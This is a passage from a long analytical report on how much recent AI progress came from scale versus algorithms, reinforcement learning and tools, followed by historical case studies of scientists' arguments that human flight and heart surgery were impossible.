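*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Algorithms and compute are then like left and right shoes. Somebody with ten left shoes and six right ones has six pairs, and it makes no sense to ask what share of the pairs came from the left shoes. If this case is roughly right, some of the argument over how much of the progress came from scale has no answer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that many past algorithmic improvements helped more at larger scales.

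Part of what looks like algorithmic progress since 2020 may have come from building larger versions of the transformer, which dates from 2017. That favours scale as the explanation, but improvements in data count against it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better training text, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The scaling laws don't describe gains from better text, because they count tokens without regard to quality.

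### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and tools

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual way to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model. Developers first train it to imitate long worked solutions. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. In a common version of the method, a program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the two attempts that scored above the average more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. Nobody has to label which steps were good. Habits such as checking a result, or abandoning an approach that isn't working, become more common because they occur more often in attempts that succeed.

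The benefits carry over unevenly to other subjects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reviews research in which training models on mathematics with reinforcement learning helped in other fields more than training them to imitate solutions did, while rarer kinds of task needed more training data of their own.

More test-time compute helps even when the model stays the same. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can check whether a solution is correct, then 100 attempts will produce a correct one about 63% of the time and 500 attempts about 99% of the time. Without such a program, the correct solution may go unnoticed among hundreds of wrong ones. A model can also use the compute for a single long chain of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it to make good use of the extra length.

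OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company first became confident in the approach he describes as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the possibility that such training only brings out what a model "already had", in which case the gains might soon run out.

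A pretrained model gives almost every possible text some small probability, so in one sense it can already produce almost any proof. If it finds a proof once in a hundred attempts, it makes sense to say that further training released an existing ability, but if it would have needed a billion attempts, training came closer to creating one.

Tools are another way to improve results. A "harness" is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes or hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, later training as giving the model access to it, and the harness as letting the model apply it.

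GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around the model (the harness) preserved its reasoning, which comes close to a controlled experiment on the harness's effect. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this run cost about $19,000, against about $26,000 with the standard harness, so a bigger budget can't explain the difference. Using many copies of a model can also help, as it did when models voted on each move of the Tower of Hanoi, but this takes more compute.

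### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

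The intermediate figures fit badly with Pachocki's view. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison may be slightly off, because in 2024 OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the sample of code was small.

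Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. He wrote in December that it had brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is partly a matter of definition. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows it.

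*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Two indexes that combine results from many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration in ability. If lower loss were the main cause of ability, they should show one. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write, so scores can rise while the loss hardly changes. Reasoning therefore depends on at least one cause besides lower loss.

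It is also unclear what made the loss fall. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and scaled up to the compute it could already afford. If so, scale and new methods arrived together. OpenAI's chart shows loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help to separate their effects.

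Pachocki's post also forecasts that "further transformative capabilities" will arrive at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast gives a number in advance, which the strong scaling hypothesis usually lacks, but it would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't name a specific ability.

### Estimates of the share

The most direct recent estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of that pace would have remained if pretraining had not improved, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when he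 measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures cover only code.

Both the 48% and the 52% include effects of scale and of other causes. The 48% comes from lower loss, which results from better algorithms and data as well as larger runs. The 52% comes from gains at a fixed loss, some of which came from using more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies good at pretraining may also be good at later training, in which case the formula may attribute gains to the wrong stage.

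The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its first reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If he is right, reinforcement learning has supplied about half of each company's progress since then. This estimate is close to Ivanov's, but both rely on the same index.

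Others credit the speed-up at Anthropic to AI agents helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast. He accepts that reinforcement learning also made progress easier, and any acceleration it explains can't be credited to AI labour.

In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* estimated that algorithmic improvements, including those in the later stages of training, multiplied effective compute by about 4.5 times each year. Judged by pretraining loss alone, the estimate was below 3 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. By the 4.5 and 4.1 figures, compute would account for slightly less than half of the progress.

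### What counts as scaling

| Change | Larger pretraining runs only | Any use of more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and more text | Scaling | Scaling |
| Better algorithms and data | Not scaling | Not scaling, though some need large runs to pay off |
| Introducing reinforcement learning | Not scaling | Not scaling |
| Doing more reinforcement learning | Not scaling | Scaling |
| Longer or repeated attempts | Not scaling | Scaling |
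| A better harness | Not scaling | Not scaling |

A 2020 prediction that larger pretraining runs would be enough poorly explains OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A broader prediction, that more compute would keep improving models in whatever form turned out to work, has done much better, but it is also much safer. Nearly every advance in AI uses more compute than the last one, so if any use of compute counts as scaling, hardly any success could be evidence against the broader prediction.

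This report counts progress as scaling only if the basic method stays the same. By that definition, scale explains part of the progress but not all of it. Training models on checkable answers was a new method for language models, and a large part of the gains then came from scaling it. De Freitas was therefore wrong to declare the game over in 2022, although compute remained central to progress.

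### The case for scale

The best-known statement of the broad view is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which predates GPT-3. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use more computation work best in the end. He described how researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a simpler approach with far more computation outperformed their programs.

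His examples include chess, where massive search won, dismaying researchers who had tried to capture how people play. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from data replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

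Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Repeated attempts at a problem are a simple form of search, and reinforcement learning is a form of learning, so the reasoning models fit his essay well, and better than they fit the idea that pretraining alone would be enough. However, Sutton generalises from successes. He doesn't discuss general methods that failed despite more computation, so we can't tell from the essay how often the approach works.

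The strongest recent evidence that pretraining itself improves reasoning comes from models reasoning without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found at OpenAI that models with a lower pretraining loss reason better without written steps. Since these models can't use a long chain of thought to reach the answer, any improvement has to come from computation inside the network. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same relationship. This is close to what one would expect from Sutskever's detective novel example.

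It supports the link between lower loss and reasoning more than it supports scale, because better data or methods can also lower the loss. Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped" transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping gives the model more steps to think with, and it is a change in design as well as a use of compute.

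### The doubters and the AAAI survey

Marcus, who argues that better prediction isn't understanding, could also credit some of the recent progress to symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts. He has long favoured these methods, and expects general intelligence to need deep learning combined with something else. Some of the largest recent gains did involve symbolic software, such as the Lean proof checker and the programs that models write and run. But Lean only checks proofs, and a language model did much of the work of finding the hardest mathematical results, a task Marcus thought such models were badly suited to.

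LeCun accepts deep learning but objects to language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, as of May 2026 he still allowed that the first general intelligence might come from another kind of deep learning. The evidence about what caused language models' progress so far has little bearing on his claim, which is about where that progress will stop.

Sutskever said in his late-2025 interview that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. A few months later, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, which looks like evidence against the view that pretraining was finished, though Sutskever had not quite said that. If gw is right that two years of accumulated research caused much of the fall, the episode supports his view.

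Sutton's doubts are the most awkward for people who cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of language models. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that these models learn to imitate what people say, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. On that view, language models rely heavily on human knowledge, which the essay warned against. Reinforcement learning answers part of this objection, because the model learns from whether its own solutions pass a check. But the model still starts from human text, and people choose most of the problems it works on.

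Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of them worked in universities and 19% in companies, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve artificial general intelligence. The Decoder adds that 60% thought at least half of the methods would have to be symbolic to achieve human-like thinking.

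The question behind the 76% was about all current approaches to AI, and about general intelligence, which takes more than reasoning. But people often quote the figure as a verdict on language models, as The Decoder did in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. It named long-term planning, continual learning and lasting memory as weaknesses. Planning has improved a great deal since then, judging by the growth in METR's time horizons. It is less clear how much memory has changed, since GPT-6 Astra did far worse at unfamiliar games when the software discarded its earlier reasoning. The survey's forecast remains unresolved, though someone asked the same question today would have much more progress to explain.

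### How long a new paradigm would take

Writing in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, the doubters' main claim that language models can't become generally intelligent and that the field needs a "new paradigm". He argues that general intelligence could still be close.

Alexander bases his estimate on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one common form, if *t* years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of the next one arriving within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*), which is one quarter when *s* is a third of *t*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026 and modern deep learning was sixteen, so he gives a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

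The answer depends heavily on which past advance one picks. The table applies the formula to other entries in Alexander's own list.

| Size of advance needed | Year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and test-time compute | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

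We can test the rule on the past. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given even odds of the next great advance by 1985, but the advance took until 2010. In 2005 it would have given even odds by 2043, when the advance was only five years away. For any gap, the date the rule gives is too early during the first half and too late during the second. Averaged over the whole wait, the rule always looks well calibrated, so passing this test is not evidence about AI. The rule is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and it does show that needing a new paradigm is no reason to be confident the wait will be long.

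Improving on the rule requires using what is known about the field. Alexander expects faster progress than the rule predicts, because AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace and AI systems are starting to help them. He also thinks a new idea would spread quickly, since companies already have the computers to scale it up. Gundlach and colleagues' results give this some support, but they also suggest a delay, because an idea whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive in the small experiments where researchers first try it.

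Alexander's estimate is also in some tension with his own claim that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. The nine years since the transformer may reflect a lack of interest in replacing it, in which case they are a poor guide to how long a serious search would take. His estimate is also for one advance, so doubters who think that learning from experience and lasting memory each need a separate breakthrough should expect a longer wait, unless researchers find both at once.

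Alexander proposes forecasting AI by extending the current trend. Even if language models fail, he argues, a new paradigm would probably take over where they stopped and continue at the same rate. Reasoning models, the newest entry in his list, provide a test of this. When they arrived, the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled instead of staying the same.

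## Why scientists said flight was impossible, and where they went wrong

The scientists who argued most carefully against human flight based their case mainly on scaling. They knew that insects, birds and small models could fly, but they doubted that a machine large enough to carry a person could. People who cite the old doubts about flight usually quote one sentence from a famous doubter and leave out this reasoning.

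### Le Conte's limit

When a body grows without changing shape, its area grows as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. A bird doubled in every dimension would have four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square foot of wing would have to carry twice the load. After another doubling the load would be four times the original, and it seems that at some size the wings must fail to hold the bird up.

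The geologist Joseph Le Conte used this square-cube law against flying machines in 1888. His argument had three premises.

1. No flying animal can weigh much more than 50 pounds.
2. No machine that people can build will work as well as an animal.
3. A flying machine, with its fuel and an engineer, must weigh at least 300 to 400 pounds.

He concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible.

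Premise 1 fits living birds quite well. The heaviest that fly, such as bustards, weigh a little over 40 pounds at most, and the ostrich can't fly. But palaeontologists have since found *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile that by common estimates weighed over 400 pounds. Even if 50 pounds were a firm limit for animals, Le Conte's argument would have failed because it leaves out speed.

### What the argument leaves out

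The lift on a wing is given by

L = ½ρv²AC

Here ρ is air density, v is speed, A is the wing's area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its tilt against the air. The square-cube argument compares A with the weight but leaves out v. Since lift grows with the square of speed, a flyer whose wings carry twice the load per square foot can stay up by flying about 1.41 times as fast.

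The power needed to fly is drag multiplied by speed. For flyers of the same shape and tilt, drag is roughly a fixed fraction of weight, so the power needed per pound rises in proportion to speed. The table applies this to larger and larger copies of a 50-pound bird. All figures except the weights are multiples of the bird's own.

| Length | Weight | Load per square foot of wing | Speed needed | Power needed per pound |
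|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 lb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 lb | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 3,200 lb | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 780,000 lb | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Le Conte's heaviest bird weighed 50 pounds and his flying machine 400, so a machine with the bird's proportions would be only twice as long. It would have to fly 41% faster and produce 41% more power per pound, which is demanding but far from physically impossible.

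The last row is about the weight of a loaded Boeing 747. If a large bird flies at around 40 miles an hour, a scaled-up copy of that weight would need to fly at about 200, and a 747 takes off at roughly 180. So the law Le Conte relied on to rule out aeroplanes gives a fair estimate of how fast a very large one must fly.

Birds can't scale up very far along the table because they depend on muscle. Larger birds flap more slowly, so a pound of their muscle tends to deliver less power, while each pound of their weight needs more power to stay up. Above some size, their muscles can't keep them in the air. This is a good explanation of why no eagle is as big as a horse, but it doesn't apply to engines, whose power per pound depends on their design. Premise 2 obscures this difference. An animal may well get more work out of its food than an engine gets out of its fuel, but staying in the air depends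 on power per pound.

The square-cube law also causes a second problem, with strength. A machine twice as long puts eight times the weight on beams with only four times the cross-section, so the material is under twice the stress. But the law applies only to exact copies, so engineers deal with this by changing the design as the machine grows, for instance by bracing the wings with wire.

Le Conte reconsidered his position in 1894, after experiments by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley had whirled flat plates through the air on a long rotating arm and measured the forces on them. He calculated that one horsepower could carry about 200 pounds at around 45 miles an hour. This was too optimistic for a real aircraft, whose body, struts and pilot add drag. The Wrights' first aeroplane carried about 60 pounds per horsepower. But the older formulas had underestimated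 lift so badly that they couldn't explain how birds stayed up. One rule, derived from Newton, made the force on a plate proportional to the square of the sine of its tilt. For a plate that rises one foot in every twenty, this gives about a fortieth of the force predicted by the formula that Langley's results supported.

### Newcomb's flying button

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, made the square-cube argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb, 1901) and again in "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", published on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. He reprinted the second article, with material from the first, as a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906).

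Newcomb's best example was in the 1903 article, as a newspaper summary called *The Prospects for Flying* confirms. An inventor makes a flying machine that fits in a watch case and can carry a button. He then builds one twice as large in every dimension. It weighs eight times as much, but its wings have only four times the area, so machine and cargo together can weigh only four times what they did before. Newcomb thought it might carry two or three buttons but never more than four.

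The limit comes sooner than Newcomb made it sound. Suppose the first machine weighs one gram and the button two, so the wings support three grams. Doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area, so they support 12 grams, but the machine now weighs eight. That leaves four grams, or two buttons. If the dimensions double again, the wings support 48 grams, but the machine weighs 64 and can't leave the ground. By this reasoning a machine that could carry a person was impossible, and Newcomb predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker.

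All of this assumes that the larger machine flies no faster than the small one. If it flew 1.41 times as fast, it would support 24 grams and could carry eight buttons. Newcomb should have seen this, because earlier in the same chapter he explains that a tilted plane can support any required weight if it moves fast enough. His example is a plane ten feet square, which would bear a man at no more than "a few hundred feet a second".

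There was also evidence against Newcomb's prediction that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker. In 1896 a steam-driven model built by Langley, with wings nearly 14 feet across, had flown more than half a mile over the Potomac.

Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had pointed out that a designer could escape the law by combining many small wings instead of enlarging one. Newcomb accepted this and said that his law covered only machines built "on the same model throughout". He allowed that ten thousand watch-case machines might carry a man, and asked only how anyone would combine their forces. He thereby conceded most of the argument, because he had shown only that inventors shouldn't enlarge a toy without redesigning it, which few of them planned to do.

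### Landing, stopping and giving up

One possible defense of Newcomb is that he ignored speed because he thought fast machines useless. He imagined an aeroplane flying at several hundred feet per second and asked how its pilot would stop. He argued that the machine would start to fall once it slowed down, and would drop as "a dead mass" if it stopped.

That speed was Newcomb's upper limit for a small plane with very little tilt. A bigger wing needs less speed, and the Wrights' wings had about 510 square feet of surface, five times as much as Newcomb's plane. Orville Wright's telegram to his father, quoted in *The Achievement of Flight*, reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour, or about 45 feet per second.

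Newcomb also considered the solution pilots now use, which is to tilt the wing more steeply as the machine slows. At small angles, lift is roughly proportional to the tilt, so at half the speed a wing needs about four times the tilt. A wing that meets the air at a slope of 3% in fast flight would need 12%, or about seven degrees, which an ordinary wing can manage. He dismissed the idea because more tilt means more air resistance. But a pilot who is landing wants to lose speed, so the extra resistance helps.

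He made a similar mistake about accidents. If a steamship's engine breaks down, the ship floats until help arrives, whereas he thought that a flying machine would fall "like a wounded bird". In fact an aeroplane without power can glide down, trading height for speed. Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s with no engine at all. (A crash killed him in 1896, so Newcomb had a point about the danger.)

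Newcomb's more general reason for pessimism was that people had wanted to fly for thousands of years and had always failed. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for centuries before proving it impossible with ruler and compass. He expected readers to answer with the argument from failed predictions, by listing philosophers who had said something was impossible before it happened. He replied that past wonders are no reason to expect one that people have "long sought and never found".

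Long failure is a reasonable objection to blind optimism, but it is weak evidence that something is impossible when the available technology has recently changed. Nobody before the nineteenth century had an engine light enough to be worth trying. The comparison with squaring the circle is also misleading, because mathematicians stopped trying once they had a proof that it was impossible, while Newcomb had only his square-cube law.

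### Was the petrol engine a new force?

Newcomb wrote that flight required a scientific discovery and that ingenious invention wouldn't be enough, but he never called it impossible under all circumstances. In 1901 he asked for "some new metal or some new force". He imagined a metal as stiff as a board and so light that a sheet 20 metres square and one millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton.

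Such a sheet contains 0.4 cubic metres of metal. It would weigh about 3.1 tonnes in steel and about 1.1 in aluminium, which factories were already producing cheaply when Newcomb wrote. Aluminium therefore almost met his weight limit, but a thin sheet of it that size would be too floppy to meet his stiffness requirement. An aeroplane doesn't need a rigid metal sheet, however. The Wrights stretched cotton cloth over a light wooden frame braced with wire, and their wings had about an eighth of the area Newcomb specified.

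His conditions were much stricter by the time of the book. He now wanted a substance "a hundred times as strong as steel" and an unsuspected form of force to use it, or else a way to reverse gravity. Without such a discovery, he thought the impossibility of flying people long distances was as well demonstrated as any physical fact. The quotation site Today in Science History credits that claim to the book, and also quotes the 1903 article, where he thought it "quite likely" that the century would bring natural forces for flying between continents. In the book this became "not impossible", so he seems to have grown slightly less hopeful after the Wrights had flown. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles in circles over a field in Ohio, though few people knew about the flight and even fewer believed it.

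The best case for Newcomb is that the light petrol engine was the new force he wrote about. He had considered only steam and electricity, but a petrol engine that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed some 180 pounds made the Wrights' flights possible. If he had written that no one would fly until engines became lighter, he would have been right about something important.

But he didn't write that, and petrol engines were not an unsuspected force in 1903, when thousands of cars already used them. It is also unclear whether flight had to wait for them. In a mailing-list post, William Beaty (1999) recalls an analysis according to which Newcomb's main mistake was failing to predict how light petrol engines would become, but an efficient steam engine could have powered an aeroplane if his other errors had been corrected. Beaty gives no reference, but other evidence supports the claim about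 steam. John Stringfellow, an English inventor, won a prize in 1868 for a steam engine that weighed about 13 pounds with its boiler and produced roughly one horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Steam engines also have to carry water, which would have kept flights short, but two American brothers flew a steam-powered aeroplane in 1933.

Newcomb himself mentions an even more awkward case, a steam-driven machine weighing over three tons, built by Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun. When Maxim began his experiments, few people believed that any large machine could lift itself off the ground by its own power. In 1894 his did so briefly, while running along rails. Newcomb says this experiment showed how an aeroplane rises, but he takes the fact that Maxim never followed it up as a sign that the remaining difficulties were insurmountable. Maxim may have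 stopped for other reasons, including the expense. And the fact that a three-ton machine rose at all is a strong objection to the argument that large machines can't support their own weight.

In 1911 a young pilot named Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted Newcomb's demonstration to rebut it, noting that the machine was made of metal, wood and canvas and used no new force or material. That seems right, because the light engine made flight possible without the new force or material Newcomb had thought necessary.

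### What Kelvin wrote

Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, is the authority people quote most often, and they usually credit him with the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." According to Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*, no one has found an authentic source for it. Respectable sites still repeat it, including MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, which dates it to 1895 and prints it just above a passage Kelvin did write.

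The genuine passage comes from a private letter of 8 December 1896. Pritchard reproduces it and describes the circumstances in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow (1860-1937)*. Britain's Aeronautical Society was close to collapse that year, with fewer than forty members and about five pounds in the bank, and six of its eleven council members had resigned. Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who had lifted men into the air with giant kites, took over as honorary secretary and wrote to prominent scientists asking them to join.

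Kelvin declined to become a member. He said Baden-Powell's work with kites had interested him greatly, but he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and he did not expect good results from any of the trials he had heard of.

Kelvin expresses strong doubt in the letter but gives no reasons. He doesn't mention weight, power or any law of physics, and he doesn't call flying machines impossible. He may have believed they were, but a three-sentence letter turning down a subscription isn't a scientific argument. The letter is evidence that a great physicist can have poor judgement about engineering, especially since Langley's model had flown seven months earlier.

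Kelvin came closer to the famous sentence in an interview that an American newspaper reported in April 1902, where he predicted that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful". The only reason he gave was about balloons, which he thought no engine could push through the air. This was already wrong, because a French army airship had flown out and returned to its starting point in 1884. The interview is better evidence than the invented quotation that Kelvin misjudged flight, though he predicted only that aircraft would not succeed in practice, not that physics ruled them out.

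### One million to ten million years

The New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903) on 9 October, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac with its pilot. The newspaper called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco".

The editorial bases its famous estimate on an analogy with evolution. It supposes that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and one with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one million to ten million years, provided people could also overcome the existing relation between weight and strength in materials. Readers who quote the range often leave out that condition. Newcomb raised the same difficulty in print two weeks later.

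These numbers have no basis. The writer multiplies the times for birds by a thousand, and those times are themselves guesses, far shorter than the millions of years that flight took to evolve. The analogy also supports the opposite conclusion, because a species has to wait at least a generation to try a different wing, while an inventor can change one overnight and test it in the morning.

The passage reads more like mockery of Langley than a forecast. It ends with a milder complaint, that the problem may attract those it interests, but to the ordinary man the effort could be put to better use elsewhere. When Langley failed again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew, the paper advised him to stop wasting his time and money on airships.

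The argument from failed predictions is about experts, so the editorial is a poor example. In it, an anonymous journalist mocked a failed experiment and picked an absurdly large number. Le Conte and Newcomb are much better examples because they gave arguments that readers could check.

### Three different claims

"They said flight was impossible" covers at least three claims, and different events refuted them.

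| Claim | Who made it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics rule it out | Le Conte in 1888 | Any powered flight with a person aboard |
| Known materials and forces are not enough | Newcomb | A long flight in a machine built from familiar things |
| It isn't worth the effort | The New York Times, and Newcomb on travel | A use that repays the cost |

Kelvin's letter doesn't belong in any of the rows, because in it he said only what he expected. His 1902 interview is closest to the last row.

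Orville Wright disproved Le Conte's original claim when he took off on 17 December 1903. That flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, so it was little evidence against Newcomb's claim, which was about long distances. Wilbur's 24-mile flight in 1905 was much stronger evidence, and Atwood's journey in 1911 refuted the claim.

Doubts about whether flight would be useful lasted far longer. Newcomb thought that a Bostonian with wings would get to New York no faster or more cheaply than by train, and that a flying machine could never carry more than its owner. The Wrights proved him wrong about passengers in 1908, when they began taking people up with them, but more people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s. His doubt that any aircraft could compete with the steamship on freight prices has held up rather well, and ships still carry most of the world's goods.

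## Heart transplantation and the claim that it could not be done

Heart transplantation sometimes appears beside flight in lists of things that experts called impossible. The surgeons usually quoted were writing in the 1880s and 1890s about whether anyone could stitch a wound in a patient's own heart. Replacing the heart raised a further problem, immune rejection, which surgeons could not solve just by operating more often.

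### Billroth's disputed remark

Theodor Billroth, a professor in Vienna and a pioneer of abdominal surgery, supposedly warned that a surgeon who tried to stitch a heart wound would lose the respect of his colleagues. The wording and date vary. In *Cardioplegia between Evolution and Revolution*, Francica, Tonelli and colleagues (2021) give one version, dated 1881, but add that it is "highly debatable" whether Billroth said it. American Heritage gives another version, dated only to the 1880s.

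*Ludwig Rehn* (Mueller, 2007) quotes Billroth as writing in 1882 that some surgeons would call a lesser operation, opening the sac around the heart, a prostitution of the surgical art and others a frivolity. The line about stitching the heart comes at the end of this quotation, after several ellipses, so it may not be from the same passage. *Recent Advances in Cardiac Surgery* (1913) credits Billroth with a much milder remark, that the heart was the only organ that "supremely baffles our skill".

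Billroth probably disapproved of operating near the heart. But even the famous version of the remark attributed to him is a warning about a surgeon's reputation, and it gives no reason to think the stitches would fail.

### Paget and the fear of touching the heart

The other standard quotation is genuine. In a textbook on chest surgery published in 1896, the English surgeon Stephen Paget wrote that heart surgery had probably reached "the limits set by Nature to all surgery". Morris (2025), in *The Matter of the Heart*, gives the whole sentence, which goes on to say that "no new method, and no new discovery" could overcome the difficulties of a heart wound. (Mueller dates it to 1894 and confuses Paget with his more famous father, Sir James.)

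Paget was more careful elsewhere in the book. A review from 1897, *The Surgery of the Chest*, quotes him as saying that chest surgery could not advance much further "on our present lines", which allows for new methods. He did not qualify his sentence about the heart in this way, so he went further than Newcomb, who allowed that a discovery might make flight possible.

Paget knew that experimenters had stitched the hearts of animals, but he found no case of anyone trying it on a patient. Axel Cappelen had done so in Norway in 1895, and Guido Farina in Rome in March 1896. Both patients died within days, Cappelen's from a bleeding artery he had missed and Farina's from an infection. That September, less than a year after Paget made his claim, Ludwig Rehn in Frankfurt put three stitches in the heart of a 22-year-old gardener who had been stabbed, and the man recovered.

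Many surgeons had believed that the slightest touch, even the prick of a needle, could stop the heart. Mueller recounts that Rehn searched the medical literature for evidence and found a single case, one of Napoleon's generals, who had supposedly died at once from a lance wound. But in the 1640s the physician William Harvey had taken a young nobleman with an open hole in his chest to see Charles I, and the king had touched the beating heart without harming him. In 1882 a surgeon named Block also reported that rabbits recovered after he stitched their hearts.

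Experts also disagreed with each other. In January 1883, Roberts wrote in *Heart-Puncture and Heart Suture as Therapeutic Procedures* that it was "more than probable" that surgeons would accept the stitching of heart wounds within a few years. In May 1896, Senn mocked the earlier surgeon Boyer in *Limits of the Art of Surgery* for believing that surgery was already perfect.

After Rehn's success, some doubters moved the limit to harder cases. Rudolph Matas wrote in 1899 that surgeons could treat stab wounds of the heart but would never treat gunshot wounds. Three years later, a surgeon in Paris repaired a heart that a bullet had passed through. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* criticizes much the same habit among people who say what language models can never do.

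By 1907 Rehn had reviewed 124 operations on heart wounds, and 40% of the patients had survived. According to Mueller, about 10% survived without surgery. The comparison is rough, because surgeons could operate only on people who reached them alive.

### Burnet's forecast

The Heart of Cape Town Museum's *The research leading to the first heart transplant* applies Paget's words to transplantation and says he could not have imagined transplants. Presumably he couldn't, but he was writing about wounds and gave no argument against transplants.

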